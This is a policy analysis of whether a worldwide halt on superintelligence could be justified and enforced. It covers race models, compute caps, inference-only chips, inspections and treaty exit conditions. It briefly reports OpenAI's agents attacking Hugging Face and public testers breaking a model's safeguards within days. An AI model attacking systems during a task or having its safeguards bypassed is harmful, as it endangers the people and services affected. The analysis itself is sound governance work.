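The same two countries can be in either position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, each of which chooses to race or to pause for safety. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. When two evenly matched states choose the same policy, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is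 82% under one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty.

The tables below apply the paper's formulas to that case, with the American payoff first. If a catastrophe costs as much as victory is worth (C = 1), the states face a prisoner's dilemma:

| C = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **United States races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

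The United States does better by racing if China pauses (0.57 against 0.50) and if China races (0.28 against 0.06). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. If a catastrophe costs four times as much as victory is worth, the result changes:

| C = 4 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **United States races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

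This is an assurance game. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 0.50 by pausing too and 0.20 by racing. If China races, the United States prefers to race. A treaty would then have to convince each side that the other had stopped, but it wouldn't have to overcome a constant incentive to cheat.

A state prefers to pause alongside its rival when

C > (W / r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here W is the share of the prize that the loser misses, r is the 15% risk from racing, B is the boost from racing (1.5 in these tables), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. For the two evenly matched states, the threshold is about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced, because a careful competitor might still win and prevent the catastrophe.

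By the same formula, an agreement would be easier to reach if the loser kept part of the prize. If it kept 30%, the threshold for evenly matched states would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, so a promise to share the benefits of AI could help as much as a warning about its dangers. The leader is easier to persuade than the follower. If one state would win 73% of the time when both choose the same policy, it prefers a mutual pause once C passes about 0.4, but its rival prefers one only once C passes about 2.8. In the model, a follower can catch up by cutting corners. If recursive self-improvement instead let the leader extend its lead, the follower would have more to gain from an agreement.

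The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and does so without risk. The payoff of 0.50 is therefore too high for a halt that might never end. The states in the model also choose only once, while real governments could watch each other and respond. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and one of its seven authors is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

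Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has since rejected international AI governance. The polls suggest growing public concern, but they are weaker evidence about the beliefs of the few people who would decide whether to race.

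Other models give governments less reason to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both end up sabotaging each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two hasty players can expect 68 points between them for every 59 that two careful players earn, so there is no dilemma without a risk of disaster. Two careful players do better overall only if haste carries more than a 13.2% chance of losing everything (1 − 59/68). A government that puts the risk at 2% and one that puts it at 20% could therefore accept the same model and choose opposite policies.

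### Which states would have to join

Any halt would have to include the United States and China, because either country's companies could carry on without the other's. Which other countries must join depends on how long the halt lasts. A country has to join if it could reach the frontier before the halt ended, or if it would supply someone who could. A six-month pause might require only the two leaders and a few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Over 20 years, many more countries could build a frontier model, so they would have to join too.

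Russia could matter even without a frontier AI developer, because it has the weapons to attack another country's. An agreement between the United States and China would give Russia less reason to attack, whether or not Russia signed.

### The case for democracies building it first

Opponents of a halt who take the dangers seriously usually argue that an authoritarian state might get powerful AI first. Powerful AI could give its first owner lasting military superiority. A dictatorship could use that superiority to coerce other countries, and use AI at home to watch every citizen and command police who never disobey. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or foreign enemies defeated them, but this one might be safe from all three. Losing the race to a dictatorship could therefore be as permanent as losing control of AI.

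A treaty might not protect democracies, because one side could cheat more easily than the other. A Chinese military laboratory that secretly broke a halt would have much less to fear from journalists, courts and its own employees than an American company would, so the halt could bind only the side that kept its word. On this view, which is roughly Amodei's, democracies are safer if they stay ahead, use part of their lead to make AI safe, and negotiate from strength. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use for harm.

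This is a strong argument against a halt by democracies alone. It works against a worldwide halt only if inspectors could miss a secret Chinese project and the winner of the race could control the AI it built.

Racing may also damage the democracy and national security it is meant to defend. Building a decisive weapon before a rival does requires speed and secrecy, which make it hard for elected representatives to supervise the work. A public aim of permanent superiority also gives China strong reason to treat the American project as a threat to its survival. The American lead, perhaps seven months, is short for an advantage that is supposed to both allow time for careful safety work and discourage an attack.

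### What happened in Geneva

The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how military powers respond to binding limits on AI. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit, or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Guterres had wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of the year. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

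The decision lay with the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any one of which can block an agreement. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

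They had reached a similar impasse five years earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. It listed China as a supporter of new law, but only of a ban on using the weapons. Such a ban would have let China keep developing them, which a halt would have to stop.

Armies have come to rely on AI. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use it to steer themselves over the last 500 metres. Governments can agree on a limit more easily before their armies depend on what it would restrict, which is a reason to negotiate early about more dangerous systems.

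But the talks are a poor guide to negotiations over superintelligence. An autonomous drone threatens the enemy far more than its owner, so a military power gives up an advantage by renouncing it. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten its owner as well. The two leading AI powers could also make an agreement without the consent of 126 other countries. Human Rights Watch suggests that willing states write their own treaty on autonomous weapons, as they did for landmines. That wouldn't work for a halt, because the states that matter most are also the most likely to stay out.

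### Power that nobody can check

A ruler who wants to seize or keep power needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that check. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that unelected people could hold power and that automated armies and bureaucracies could make authoritarian governments unusually durable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists concentrated power beside loss of control among the main risks if AI becomes highly autonomous.

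A company could gain such power without a coup. It could keep its best model for itself and use it to hack, invest, do research and lobby better than anyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate it.

The American government can still control its AI companies, as its June directive to Anthropic showed. The episode is less reassuring about the government itself, because a few officials made the decision and outsiders could only ask them to reverse it.

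A halt would stop any company or government from building a more powerful system, but it could protect whoever leads today. Suppose the leading company trained its best model with 10 units of computing before a treaty capped training runs at 5. No challenger could legally match it, and the leader would save the cost of training a successor. A halt that only forbade models more capable than today's best would let challengers catch up, which would spread power more widely but also spread dangerous capabilities, including the cyber skills that developers now restrict.

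Countries without frontier companies would notice the same problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states and asked all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. A halt on AI would probably need a similar bargain, such as guaranteed access to existing models. It would also need enforcers powerful enough to inspect the world's most valuable computers, and somebody would have to stop them from abusing that power.

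Narrower measures deal with the problem more directly. Competition law can prevent mergers, and legislators can require several branches of government to approve the military use of an advanced model. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could report a company that was secretly using a model for its own political ends. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar access across the industry, though the accord is voluntary. All these checks require a government that wants them, so they offer little protection against one that intends to take the power for itself.

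### Lost jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is taking jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford University economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. There was no relative decline for older workers in the same occupations. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

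Critics point out that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford economists compare workers within the same company, which removes shocks that affect all its staff but not ones that fall mainly on new recruits. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations across the whole American economy had not changed much faster than it did when computers and the internet spread. This finding and the Stanford one can both be right, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

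A halt would do less for these workers than its supporters suggest, because companies could keep installing existing models, and many have barely started. National governments can help more directly by paying for retraining and income support, taxing the profits from automation, or requiring a qualified person to make certain decisions. Unions can slow adoption too. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI.

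Supporters of a worldwide halt reply that competition between countries will weaken such rules. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $20,000. A tax of more than $30,000 on the system would save the job if customers could buy only from domestic companies. But if a foreign company can do the work online with untaxed AI, customers will buy from it instead, and the country will lose both the job and the tax revenue.

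The reply is correct for work that crosses borders easily, such as programming and translation, but much weaker for hospitals, schools and building sites. Governments can also tax purchases instead of production, as they do with value-added tax, so that domestic and foreign suppliers pay the same. Taxing profits is harder because many of the leading AI companies are American. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and the United States has since negotiated an exemption for its companies. This difficulty is a good reason for countries to cooperate on tax, which they could do without halting AI development.

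If AI could do almost all work more cheaply than people, governments would lose much of the income tax they depend on, and workers would lose the leverage that strikes give them. Rulers who needed neither taxpayers nor workers would have less reason to listen to them. Mass unemployment would then add to the danger of concentrated power, and income support alone would not restore workers' influence.

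### The five tests

| Test | Military rivalry | Concentrated power | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | War and coercion cross borders | It begins at home but can extend abroad | Partly, through trade |
| Remaining developers | A rival that continues keeps the fear alive | A country can check its own companies, but not foreign governments | Foreign AI still competes for some work |
| Stage | An unfinished project can provoke an attack | Secret internal use may be enough | When employers adopt AI |
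| Narrower remedies | Resilience and hotlines reduce the danger but do not remove it | Competition law and outside evaluators, if the government is willing | Taxes, income support and labour law |
| Use of time | Helps if states build trust and inspection | May spread power or entrench the leaders | Helps only if legislators use it |

Of these three risks, military rivalry gives the strongest support for a worldwide halt. Neither side can end the race alone, and a rule that covered only the release of models would not reassure a government that feared its rival's unfinished project. But this argument assumes that AI could give one side a decisive advantage, which it may not, and that governments fear the race more than they want to win it. If they see AI mainly as a better weapon, they will probably treat a halt as they treated the proposals in Geneva. They have a much stronger reason to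 stop if they also believe that the winner could lose control of its AI.

The risk of concentrated power does not justify a halt by itself, because a halt's effect on that risk depends heavily on who may catch up and who enforces it. The risk is a good reason to insist on outside checks whether development stops or continues. Job losses fail the stage test and the test of narrower remedies, and the evidence up to December 2026 supports addressing them through national policy and some cooperation on tax.

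## Whether a worldwide halt could be enforced, and when it would end

Governments that want to stop will do so only if they can tell whether their rivals have stopped too. The difficulty of enforcement also affects whether a halt is justified, because a halt that binds only careful developers may leave most of the danger in place.

A halt can reduce the risk without being perfectly enforceable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if everyone races, 1% if a halt holds, and 15% if somebody breaks it in secret, because a hidden project gets less scrutiny. The halt then lowers the risk as long as the chance of a secret violation is below 64%. If a hidden project would raise the risk to 30%, the chance of a violation has to be below 31%. These figures are invented and leave out the downsides of a halt, but in this example whether a halt reduces the risk depends on how dangerous a broken halt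 would be, as well as how likely it is to break.

The time gained also depends on which countries take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that an American halt alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

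The six-month estimate may be too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. An American halt would gradually leave Chinese companies with nothing new to copy. Even so, a delay of a year or two is much shorter than the decades that MIRI's researchers think the world may need.

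### What the MIRI agreement would limit

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The agreement would sort new training runs by their total compute:

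| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would have prohibited training either. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would let the parties revise the limit.

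Anyone who owned a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. The owner of an unmonitored cluster that size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without asking for it, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

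The coalition would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored training runs, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar method, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

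### How the coalition would find violations and respond

Before inspectors could check existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would have to find them through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them. In the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, so that fewer visits were needed.

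The coalition would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't join. It would respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Those means could include sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but governments would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. That would reduce the risk of attacking a harmless project by mistake, though it wouldn't make an attack on a nuclear-armed state any safer.

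Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such an agreement. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent, then adding restrictions in stages, as arms-control negotiators have usually done. This is politically sensible, but it conflicts with their own warning about delay. Once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a limit on training would no longer be enough, and authorities would also have to control how people use chips for existing models. If the stages proceed slowly, the limit on training might come after that point.

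### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

A compute limit gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If research continued at that rate, the agreement's limits would have to shrink quickly to provide the same protection:

| Years after the halt begins | Compute for a model as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP run gives today | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit |
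|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 chips |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07 chips |

Without limits on research, authorities would have to monitor anyone who owned a single H100 chip within three years. Within five, a training run too small to require approval would produce a model as good as one that the agreement forbids today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, though its designers say they would rather not restrict research.

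The compute limit would gain several years even if the research ban failed completely. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for five months, the run used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,300 times the agreement's upper limit. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run within the limit would match Astra after about six and a half years. If the ban cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, matching Astra would take nearly 18 years.

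A ban could plausibly slow research that much, because developers could no longer test new ideas in large training runs, and many researchers would find other work. Stopping research altogether would be much harder. Experiments below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and researchers can take their ideas to another country without moving any equipment. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a secret laboratory made a similar discovery, inspectors would have little warning.

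*Is a pause enforceable*, the introduction to a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, where dangerous training runs become too small to find. Nobody knows where that point is. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists new ways of developing AI among the changes that would be almost impossible to reverse. A government that waited until one appeared might permanently lose the option of a compute-based halt.

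The capability at which a halt begins also affects how much warning there is of a violation. In arms control, breakout time is the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to break an agreement. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to AI and argues that a higher threshold leaves less warning, because more capable models help a violator work faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would extend the warning to perhaps a decade or more, but they decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

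### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different approach, a "hardwired" pause in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. The new chips would restrict operations that training requires, and designers could also prevent them from running any model that regulators hadn't approved. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the pause might last 10 years.

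Smugglers would then have much less to gain. An H100 smuggled out of a monitored facility can still train a model, but an inference-only chip would be of little use for training anywhere. David Krueger, another co-author, emphasises this advantage in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). Countries would phase out the old chips once enough of the new ones were available.

One design for such chips builds an approved model permanently into the circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes an existing example, the HC1 from the startup Taalas. Three of the proposal's authors point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips have limited appeal while developers replace their models so often, and that a pause would make them a better investment.

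A more flexible chip that could run several models would be harder to secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It warns that owners could probably use some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training quite easily. Designers would have to make training deliberately inefficient and expect skilled engineers to look for workarounds. Even a perfect inference-only chip could help a secret project indirectly, because an approved model's answers can be used to train another model.

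**Whether factories would comply.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and their mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China can build the next-best type of machine, but Fithian says it still imports components. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of chipmaking machines for now. They would still have to watch the factories closely, because a plant that makes inference-only chips has much of the equipment needed to make training chips.

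According to *The Closing Window*, new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Fithian is more optimistic about tracking the old ones, because they are expensive and companies leave records when they buy them or claim tax deductions. Krueger reports that the researchers estimate governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips.

Even a small shortfall could matter. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips, one government secretly controls all the missing ones, and it can use them together as efficiently as OpenAI used its own:

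| Share located | Chips still hidden | Time for a run the size of Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 2.5 months |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 25 months |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 21 years |

At 99.9%, the violator would need more than two years to match a model that already exists. But if training efficiency had tripled every year, a run begun two years into the pause would match that model in less than three months. The hardwired pause therefore has the same weakness as MIRI's compute limit. The pause's proposers acknowledge in Mint that how long it could last depends on how fast training efficiency improves. Tax records are also less reassuring when the violator is the government, which can omit its army's purchases from them.

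Holliday says the proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has done so. If a superpower refused, other countries could slow it by denying it equipment, but Fithian thinks that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

### Why a government might keep the agreement

The authors in Mint expect governments to weigh what they could gain now by cheating against what they would lose later if the agreement collapsed. Suppose the agreement is worth v a year to a government, and cheating adds g a year until others discover it after D years. The agreement then ends and is worth nothing. If the government values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, cheating pays when

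g > v × δ^D / (1 − δ^D)

With δ at 0.9, a government benefits from cheating only if it adds more than nine times the agreement's annual value, assuming inspectors would discover it within a year. If discovery takes five years, 1.4 times is enough. Faster detection can therefore discourage cheating without any additional punishment. A less patient government, with δ at 0.7, would cheat for 2.3 times the annual value even if discovery took one year.

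This argument fails if a government could cheat and win permanently before anyone noticed. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, and expects to control it, has little reason to fear losing the agreement later. Enforcing a halt therefore depends partly on governments agreeing about the danger, because no inspection system could detect every violation by a government determined to cheat.

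### What inspectors would need to see

Counting chips can reveal an undeclared data centre, but it reveals little about what researchers do in a declared one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a simpler method, Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read, but not alter, their communications, work logs, code and records of computer use. The companies' existing monitoring systems could supply much of this information, so the method wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

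Whole-Lab Inspection could detect banned reinforcement learning or AI agents doing research on their own, which a chip census might miss. But it would expose companies' secrets to a rival government, and inspectors still couldn't find a lab that a government had hidden. A serious agreement would therefore need both inspection inside companies and a search for chips outside them.

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest a lighter form of verification in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their computing among customers, capabilities research, safety research and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They think a year is most likely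 not enough, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

The group's more ambitious Plan A includes a five-year verified pause from 2035 to 2040, during which inspectors would count chips and companies could train models only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that during a long pause like this, the world's supply of computing keeps growing, so a secret project can move faster later in the pause than at the start, and other countries have less time to respond. If a violator could divert 1% of a stock that doubled every year, the diverted chips would do 16 times as much work after four years. Inspectors would have to keep improving to preserve the same warning time. The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink.

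Governments could also make violations physically harder. Finke mentions proposals for countries to hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that they could stop it by withholding them, but cautiously assumes that no such system will exist. Without one, the main penalty for breaking an agreement would be a damaged reputation, which matters most to a state that still expects to need other countries' trade.

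### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent retaliation by letting one government quickly explain an accident to the other. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

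Verification requires much more. A government that uses an incident channel decides what to report, while inspectors need access to things that it might prefer to hide. Before either side could confirm a halt, the two would have to:

- declare their chips and data centres;
- admit inspectors and agree on what they may see;
- settle which evidence proves a violation;
- agree on the response.

Officials can use a dialogue to negotiate these terms, but holding one doesn't settle any of them. Nautilus notes that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

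In September, Amodei ranked some possible agreements by difficulty, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by an agreement to test models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A complete halt would require more than any of these. The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the confidence-building measures that begin MIRI's staged plan, several steps before any limit on training.

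Technical preparation would take time even if both governments changed their minds. Fithian says the tools for verifying what chips are doing are still being developed. But governments have accepted intrusive inspections before when they thought the danger was great enough. Finke points out that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, which was unprecedented at the time.

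### How other treaties end

The parties to a halt would also have to agree when it should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found that none of them states what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end because it had succeeded. They set time limits or explain how a dissatisfied party may leave:

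| Treaty | Duration | How a party may leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | For any reason, with two years' notice | Several parties violated it, and Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | After extraordinary events | North Korea left in 2003; many states don't recognise its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | After extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
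| START, 1991 | 15 years, then a possible 5 more | After extraordinary events, with six months' notice | The United States and Russia reached new agreements |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, then up to 5 more | After extraordinary events, with three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No time limit | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

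A treaty can also fail even if no country leaves it. No party has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States and Russia have accused each other of violating it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation.

Finke's main precedent for a halt on AI is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members weren't yet certain enough to commit to specific cuts, so they agreed to study the problem first. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

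### Conditions for relaxing a halt

Finke judges possible conditions by four desiderata, listed here from the most important to the least:

- accuracy: the condition should show whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy its wording or opponents of AI try to prolong the halt;
- preservation of sovereignty: a country that changes its mind should have a plausible way out;
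- verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds;
- precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

The order rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. Finke grades the candidates as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
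|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | – | High | – | Medium |

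No condition for ending the halt scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed end date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. A rating of medium accuracy seems too high for a period without incidents. Finke concedes that someone could stage an incident to prolong the halt, and a lack of incidents with limited models is little evidence that more capable ones are safe.

Of the possible conditions for ending a halt, progress in preparedness is the most relevant to whether development could safely resume, but somebody would have to define it. A council of experts could estimate the remaining risk, though governments might reject its judgement or weigh unemployment and extinction differently. Alternatively, negotiators could require specific technical results, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements or a full account of the concepts a model uses to produce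 its answers. Researchers can't yet produce either for frontier models.

Passing a stress test is easier, but the result can be misleading. In one study that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the paid test alone could have relaxed its limits on a system whose safeguards members of the public would soon break.

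### Finke's recommendation and the four-month notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits and to judge whether developers had met them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Once developers met the conditions, the compute limit would rise in steps. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

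Gradual increases would let researchers test their safety methods on slightly more capable models before developers went further. They would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump when the halt ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused during an agreement could cause very fast progress afterwards. A hardwired pause would leave fewer training-capable chips for such a jump, because factories would have to resume making them.

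A country could withdraw earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the record for building a frontier data centre. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them, and members need time to respond before it catches up. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements, so nearly three quarters of them had a period about as long or longer.

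The notice period makes sense if members keep data centres that they can quickly use for training again. It fits a hardwired pause poorly, because after several years members might have few suitable chips left and need much longer than four months to resume. It could also weaken trust between members, since each would know that the others might lawfully resume frontier development within months. Finke includes the clause mainly because some country outside the agreement might be able to develop frontier AI, and would leave it out if there were no such country.

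The five-year deadline gives considerable power to any member that wants to resume development, because that member could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would prevent a single member from vetoing a decision but make the agreement less attractive to countries outside the group.

### When members have different reasons to stop

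Finke requires the later conditions to cover several dangers because members may join for different reasons. Each reason implies a different answer to when the halt should end:

| Reason for the halt | What would justify ending it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Alignment methods that work on more capable models | Testing them may require building such models |
| Recursive self-improvement | Reliable limits on AI's part in building its successors | A company may find ways around the limits |
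| Cyberattacks | Essential systems patched, with new fixes installed quickly | The next model may find new flaws |
| Biological weapons | Screening that recognises new designs, and faster vaccines | Designs may improve faster than defences |
| Military rivalry | Assurance that neither side is about to gain a decisive advantage | The assurance may disappear when the halt ends |
| Concentrated power | Independent checks on companies and governments | The people who must accept the checks may refuse |
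| Lost jobs | Income support and a workable tax system | Legislators may not act |

For loss of control, MIRI's draft suggests ending the halt once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. Its conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that would develop AI cautiously. A halt makes some of this harder, because researchers can't test a method on a model that nobody may build. Raising the compute limit in small steps would help, but anyone who fears that the next step could be irreversible will object to it.

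Inspectors could soon ease military rivalry by assuring each side that the other was complying, but that assurance would last only while the inspectors stayed and the limits held. If the United States and China ended the halt as soon as they trusted each other to obey it, they would restart the race. They would need something to replace the halt, such as a joint project or permanent inspection of both sides' laboratories.

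Suppose one government joins because of cyberattacks, another because of military rivalry and a third because it fears losing control. If each has an independent 50% chance of seeing its own condition for ending the halt met within five years, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will be satisfied by then, a 12.5% chance that none will be, and a 75% chance that only one or two will be. A government whose problem has gone away still bears the burdens of the halt but has less reason to comply. The halt would continue until the last government is satisfied if the agreement requires every condition to be met, but it could end once the first is satisfied if any member can refuse to renew it.

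The members could settle part of this in advance by agreeing on a separate condition for ending each restriction. A ban on publishing the weights of models with dangerous cyber skills could end when essential systems were secure, while the limit on training continued until researchers had better evidence about alignment. The government that had joined because of cyberattacks would then need another reason to accept the training limit, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits once development resumed.

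## What a halt would cost, and whether it could make things worse

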